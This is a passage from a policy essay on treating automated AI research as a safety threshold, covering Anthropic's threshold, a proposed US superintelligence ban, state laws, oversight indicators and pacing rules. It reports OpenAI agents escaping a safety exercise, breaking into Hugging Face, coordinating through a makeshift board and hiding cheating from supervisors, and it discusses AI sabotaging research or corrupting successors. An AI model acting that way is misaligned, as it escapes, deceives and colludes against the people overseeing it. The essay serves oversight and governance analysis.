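Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy doesn't require a pause at this point, and Mythos 5.2 stayed available.

Anthropic had already started some of the work it plans to do at the threshold. It had launched its ambitious security projects by April. It had also promised to make its own staff and systems better at finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared its results with those of the reward programmes for its biological weapons safeguards.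 The crossing can't have caused this earlier work, though Anthropic may have hurried because it saw the threshold approaching.

The most definite new duty is outside review, which Anthropic plans to get from at least one independent expert body for its risk reports once it meets the threshold. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. They receive the report almost in full, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic must issue a risk report at least every six months, so the next one is due by about mid-February 2027.

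Anthropic's detailed rules require a full review when a report leaves out important information and covers a "highly capable" model, which the company defines as one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has announced that its trend has crossed the threshold but hasn't named a model that has, which leaves some doubt about whether the requirement applies. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in use inside the company poses much greater risks than earlier ones, but a finding about the general trend doesn't trigger that duty.

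On the public record, crossing the threshold mainly changed what Anthropic disclosed. The company published no limit in response on how it uses AI in its own research. This is consistent with its policy, which sets out plans for security, monitoring and reporting at the threshold and lets the company decide whether to continue.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill in September 2026. It would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system. The bill had not become law by early December.

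*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. This is a lower bar than most researchers use, since a system that only equalled people across many fields would be superintelligent under the bill.

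The bill also reaches systems below that bar. It bans any system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six of these. Del Schlangen, writing in the magazine Reason, quotes the one that comes first: the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes several others. Systems that exist today might already have five of the traits:

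| Precursor trait | Present systems it might cover |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | The Claude models that lead about a quarter of the research work at Anthropic |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Possibly the models that Anthropic releases only with special safeguards against this |
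| Deceiving people | The same OpenAI agents, which tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors |
| Modifying its own functions | Possibly agents that rewrite the software connecting them to their tools |

The break-in influenced the sponsors. Sanders referred to it when he announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents had escaped from a safety exercise and were looking for answers to help them complete their assignment.

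The scope of the research trait depends on what "automate" means. If it means doing all of AI research without people, no present system qualifies. If automating part of the process is enough, most good coding agents might qualify. It is similarly unclear whether the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly". Schlangen argues that "automate" needs no such qualification and that the sponsors settled the matter when they announced the bill by saying that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", a description under which the bill would outlaw models that people already use.

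The ban covers developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, and a company couldn't avoid it by using a research model internally instead of releasing it. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done.

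Covering present systems is part of the sponsors' purpose. Sanders told reporters that if the leaders of AI companies acknowledge they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. His description of those commitments fairly describes the company thresholds. He also said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A program that only reads medical scans might well have none of the traits, but a general-purpose model that helps find new drugs could easily have several.

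Some people in the technology industry told Casar they opposed a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement, but the American ban wouldn't depend on one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Meanwhile, President Trump was describing AI as a race the United States had to win.

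### Casar's narrower ban

On 6 November, the day after METR published its findings about Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released five days later, he said that a "skinny bill" on this alone should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support.

A ban of this kind would leave out the new department and the general pause, but it would need an even clearer definition than the original bill needed. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to that bill, which, as Schlangen notes, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. Ord uses the term broadly to mean AI systems helping to build better AI systems, and a ban on that would cover ordinary work at every leading company. If the term instead meant AI that improves itself with no human help, a company might avoid the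 ban by having one person approve each step.

Lawmakers could borrow a company's definition, but the companies' definitions also have problems as legal tests. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on what the company expects, and a court would struggle to decide when an expectation amounted to an offence. OpenAI's fivefold sign is more objective, but no one can confirm it until very fast progress has lasted several months.

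### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large AI developers to explain how they manage severe risks, but neither law sets a threshold for automated research. The laws give some legal force to frameworks that companies used to write voluntarily. The most demanding rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

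California's law explicitly covers AI that a company uses only internally. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

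New York amended its law to follow California's closely. The main difference is the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) lists a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, which is very little for companies of this size.

Neither state requires a company to ask permission before using AI for research, or to slow down if the research accelerates. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A doubling of the pace of research wouldn't in itself meet that definition, so a company would have to report on faster research only as far as it made such an incident more likely.

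The laws might also miss the models that matter most. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its rules on internal use apply only to frontier models. Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below that line, including some of the most advanced. If he counted everything the law counts, those models fall outside the rules on internal use, however much research they do. The faster software improves, the more capable a model can be while staying under a fixed limit on computing power. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

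## Arguments for and against treating research automation as a threshold

Companies and governments could wait until superintelligence arrives before imposing new duties or limits. The argument for acting earlier, when AI gains research-accelerating capabilities, has five premises:

- A. Superintelligence would be too late a point to act.
- B. Research-accelerating capabilities come before it.
- C. The time between the two may be short.
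- D. People can recognise the capabilities in time.
- E. Acting on them costs less than missing them.

Conclusion: some duties or limits should begin when AI gains these capabilities.

Premise A is plausible because, as Chan and colleagues point out, legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. A government that waited until AI could outthink it might also be unable to enforce its decisions. But it is possible to act too early. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Premise A therefore sets a latest date for acting, but doesn't show that the automation of research is the best time to act.

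Premise B follows almost directly from the claim, since AI has to be able to do the research before the research can produce superintelligence. But some dangers may come even earlier, so a threshold for research can't replace thresholds for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

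Premise C needs only a "may", and forecasts of the interval run from months to many decades. How much a short interval matters depends on premise E. Let p be the chance that a short and dangerous interval follows, H the harm it would do, e the share of that harm that acting at the threshold would prevent, and K the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

p × e × H > K

If p is 10% and e is 20%, a policy is worth adopting if its burden is no more than 2% of the harm. Someone who puts p at 1% should accept only a tenth of that burden, which might still allow a reporting rule but not a long pause. The formula is crude, because nobody can put a convincing number on a catastrophe and a bad policy can itself do harm.

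Doing nothing is also politically risky. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, warns that if serious risks appeared without any preparation, public pressure could lead to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. Even someone who dislikes regulation might prefer a threshold to such measures.

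### Recognising the threshold in time

Premise D is probably the weakest of the five, since neither Anthropic nor METR could rule out that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's threshold. Better measurement would help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators:

| Source of the data | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; AI compared with people and with mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research; tests for misbehaviour; the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance |
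| Surveys | Staff views on how much AI helps; how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work under different levels of review; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Company records | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing power's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

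Several of these measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can grow even when people work as hard as before. If reviewers can check 1,000 changes a week and AI starts to produce 5,000, 4,000 go unchecked. AI could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept.

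No single indicator is enough. Rising scores on research tasks show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. Sabotage tests show whether a company would catch an AI that was told to misbehave, but not whether an AI would misbehave without being told to. Indicators are more informative in combination. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be a much clearer warning than either change alone.

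A company could track all 14 metrics and still not know when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish similar figures, but that neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits. The paper suggests testing the researchers instead. An independent auditor would choose an experiment or a change to the training method, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work that depended on it would stop until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

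This gives a definite trigger and tests something important. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code was rising while human reviewers made fewer comments per line. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". But a team could understand every change it made and still be improving its models dangerously fast, so the audits would need to be used alongside a measure of speed.

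### The case for a threshold

The case for preparing early depends on AI speeding up some things more than others. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence might keep pace with each other, because both happen mostly on computers. Rapid progress is most dangerous where defence needs factories, laws or public agreement.

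Outsiders may also have little warning. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was that releasing them would help competitors. Another was the shortage of chips. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, so a company could gain more by using the model than by selling access to it. Others thought companies would have to release their models to show investors growing revenue.

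A threshold that applies only at public release would not cover a model that the company never releases. Existing laws address part of this problem, but Fist and colleagues say that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in.

Human oversight could weaken even if progress didn't accelerate. Chan and colleagues expect people who do less of the research to lose chances to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. That would make it harder to catch an AI system trying to corrupt its successors, the danger Ord describes. In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that this leaves open what counts as meaningful approval. A person could technically comply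 by approving 500 changes a day without reading them, but that would defeat the rule's purpose.

Faster progress would also make a small lead more important. If a company three months ahead of its rival began to progress ten times faster, its lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues worry that faster progress could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might threaten or attack it first to prevent that. People with secret access to the best systems could also use those systems against the institutions meant to limit their power.

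Davidson (2025) points out in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that companies know roughly how many chips their competitors have, so each can currently rule out that another is making extremely rapid progress. A software intelligence explosion would remove that reassurance, and companies might rush because they feared that a rival had already done so. Trustworthy reports from each company could restore some of the reassurance, but a public announcement that one company had crossed a threshold could also alarm its rivals into going faster.

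### Objections and replies

AI takes over research gradually, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. Speed limits are too, and they still work. Companies can also set light requirements at an early level of automation and heavier ones at a later level. Davidson considers AI very dangerous once it could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023, but proposes that companies respond once it has doubled the pace.

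A more difficult problem is that a precise rule may measure the wrong thing. A forecaster told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. Participants in the study were split on whether such lines were a good idea. A rule about scores on ten coding tasks would be easy to apply, but a model might do well on the tasks without speeding up research, or do poorly and still speed it up. Using several indicators reduces this problem but makes the rule harder to enforce.

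Another difficulty with measuring speed is that progress can accelerate for reasons other than research automation. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models. A threshold set at double the old pace would almost have been crossed then, although AI was doing little of the research. Davidson would therefore count an acceleration only if AI is a plausible cause, and would have the company pause while it investigates.

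Most of the data is available only to the company, which gives it both the means and a motive to choose a convenient answer. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem. They are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, like the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law requiring them. They would help the public only if they were free to publish their findings, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment show how much a company can still withhold.

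Limits on AI research could delay other benefits, because the same abilities are useful in medicine, ordinary software and safety research. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay can do. Fist and colleagues reply that a limit can apply to what companies do with AI rather than what AI can do. Once automated research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and chips from the riskiest work to safety research, defences and new applications. Progress could still be much faster than today.

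That reply works well for a model that already exists. It works less well for a future model that would have been better at finding drugs, because slowing AI research delays that model too. It also requires someone to separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable, but the same experiment can advance both.

People may also stop taking a threshold seriously if a company crosses it and nothing terrible happens. One researcher predicted to Field and colleagues that any limit set now would look "pretty silly" later. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its threshold, and no catastrophe had followed by early December. But a warning is supposed to come before the danger, so one month without a catastrophe is little evidence of whether Anthropic set the threshold in the right place. Several years without one would be stronger evidence, and a good rule would include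 a review date.

Another worry is that a limit would help companies it doesn't bind, so Chinese companies might catch up if American ones slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. That holds only for companies that are still behind. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

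Davidson would let a company break its own speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception protects careful companies, but most companies believe their rivals are less careful, so they could easily invoke it routinely unless an outsider decides when it applies.

Within a country, rules that are expensive to follow give large companies an advantage, and a government could use them to protect a company it favours. Chan and colleagues would reserve the stronger reporting and auditing duties for companies whose AI is among the best at research or exceeds a set level. This would spare small companies but wouldn't stop a government from misusing the rules. To guard against such misuse, Fist and colleagues want lawmakers to avoid creating any new regulator that would be easy to abuse.

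Finally, research automation may not be a special threshold. If ideas get harder to find too quickly, chips run short or the feedback loop stops well below superintelligence, premises 3 to 5 of the claim fail and AI that speeds up research is just another useful technology. That would seriously weaken the case for a pause or a ban. It would weaken the case for oversight much less, because corrupted successors and a shortage of time for safety research are risks even without an intelligence explosion.

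### Four designs at one laboratory

At a hypothetical laboratory, the best model's score on a broad capability index used to rise by 15 points a year. Six months ago the pace doubled to 30 points. AI now leads 30% of the laboratory's research, and its newest model can complete six of ten test projects in AI research without help. Each row of the table shows a different kind of rule applied to this laboratory, with trigger levels chosen for illustration.

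| Rule | Result at this laboratory | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test: act if a model completes five of the ten projects | Triggered, possibly before anyone used the model | A sudden jump in ability | Gains from many weaker systems working with people | False alarms, and new tests whenever models outgrow the old ones |
| Automation share: act when AI leads half the research | Not triggered | People leaving the research process, even at a steady pace | A small share of the work that matters a great deal | Tracking staff time, and disputes over what "leads" means |
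| Measured speed-up: act after three years of progress in 18 months | Not triggered for another year | Real acceleration, including from causes nobody tested for | A fast acceleration, until it is well under way | Access to private data and repeated tests of old and new models |
| Cap on gains: no more than five points a quarter | Reached after two months of each quarter | Rapid gains from any cause | Dangerous abilities that the index doesn't measure | Slower progress, including harmless progress |

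The laboratory has not yet met the third rule, which is one of Davidson's. It made one year of progress in the 12 months before the change and another year in the six months since, for a total of two years of progress in 18 months. The rule's long period prevents a lucky result from triggering it, but also means that it takes longer to detect a real speed-up. Davidson would accept one year of progress in six months if AI was very likely the cause, and the laboratory has just met that version of the rule.

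Davidson combines the measurement of speed with a capability test because each makes up for the other's main weakness. The test only has to be easy enough that a model which failed it couldn't triple the pace of research, so nobody has to estimate in advance how large the speedup will be. If a model passes but the company doubts that it is dangerous, a few employees can try it in a controlled experiment while the company holds off on wider use.

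The share of AI research that is automated doesn't reliably indicate how fast the research is progressing, as this laboratory's example shows, but a high share is a good reason to check whether people are still overseeing the work properly. Setting a threshold at half would also create a bad incentive, because a company could stay below it by having people approve work they don't understand.

The cap is the only one of the four that limits progress directly. It doesn't require anyone to prove that AI caused the acceleration, and five points a quarter still allows progress a third faster than the old pace. But a company could keep finding better methods while it waited and then use them all at once.

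A threshold can also miss progress if it tracks the wrong measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would have missed most of that gain. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

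This laboratory would get the most useful warning by combining a capability test with the shorter measurement of speed. Whether it should stop anything in response to the warning is a separate question.

### Reporting, safeguards, a pause or a ban

Required reporting is the easiest measure to justify. It is worthwhile if a dangerous acceleration is merely possible and outsiders can't see it. Even if the acceleration never came, reporting would replace guesses with data. Chan and colleagues list it first among their three priorities for governments. They suggest required reports on how much research AI does, how fast models are improving, what limits progress and how companies oversee AI.

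Supporters of reporting disagree about how much the law should require. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish technical figures on automation voluntarily, and want the law to require only information about risk, such as safety incidents and how a company manages them. Voluntary reporting protects trade secrets better, but a company can stop publishing the figures just when they become alarming.

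Justifying safeguards requires the stronger claim that automated research creates dangers that present protections can't handle. The safeguards Davidson lists include security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, monitoring that can prevent AI from corrupting its successors, and approval by an outside body for any decision to improve AI rapidly. Chan and colleagues, whose second priority is to steer and constrain an explosion, add that some automated research could run on networks with no outside connection. These measures take time to build, so a company that started on them at the threshold would probably be late.

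A waiting period falls between a safeguard and a pause. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a leading model before using it in AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and could lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Making researchers wait before using each new AI may delay superintelligence only slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing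 to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude were enough to reach dangerous levels, as Häggström supposes, the 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

Even so, two weeks of testing could reveal a serious fault before the model had helped to build its successor. Several people have suggested ways to make the wait count for more:

- annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would start the clock when the company gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model, so that it couldn't test one version and use another.
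- Dwarkesh Patel would start it only when the company releases the model to the public, as AdamYedidia's *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026) reports. Patel reasons that a company which doesn't trust the public with a model shouldn't trust the model to build its successor.
- Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

Patel's version would also end secret use of the best models, but it could put dangerous abilities in many more hands.

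The case for a pause also requires that the danger be serious enough to justify delaying benefits, that companies use the extra time well, and that rivals not simply take over the lead. Davidson supports a pause at the warning level only for companies that lack the protections on the list. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Stopping may be more feasible than Amodei suggests, at least within one country, because a government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, as Lifland and colleagues point out. As a less drastic alternative, they suggest requiring at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results companies would have to publish, which would leave at most 5% for everything else.

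Their preferred long-term rule is a limit on risk itself, as estimated by independent assessors, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed just below that limit would still run a risk of about 11% a year. A rule of this kind therefore depends heavily on the number chosen, and nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably.

A permanent ban on automating AI research needs the strongest justification because, unlike a pause, it wouldn't end when safeguards were ready. It makes sense only if no achievable safeguard would be enough or the benefits could never justify the risk. The possibility that research automation could lead quickly to superintelligence doesn't establish either condition. A ban that covered every use of AI in AI research would also stop much safety research.

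Chan and colleagues' third priority, preparing society to adapt, mostly doesn't need a threshold. They recommend emergency plans for sudden job losses or a loss of control over AI, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and safeguards against governments' misuse of AI. Much of this would be valuable even if AI progress continued at its present pace, so governments have little to gain by waiting for a company to announce that it has crossed a threshold.
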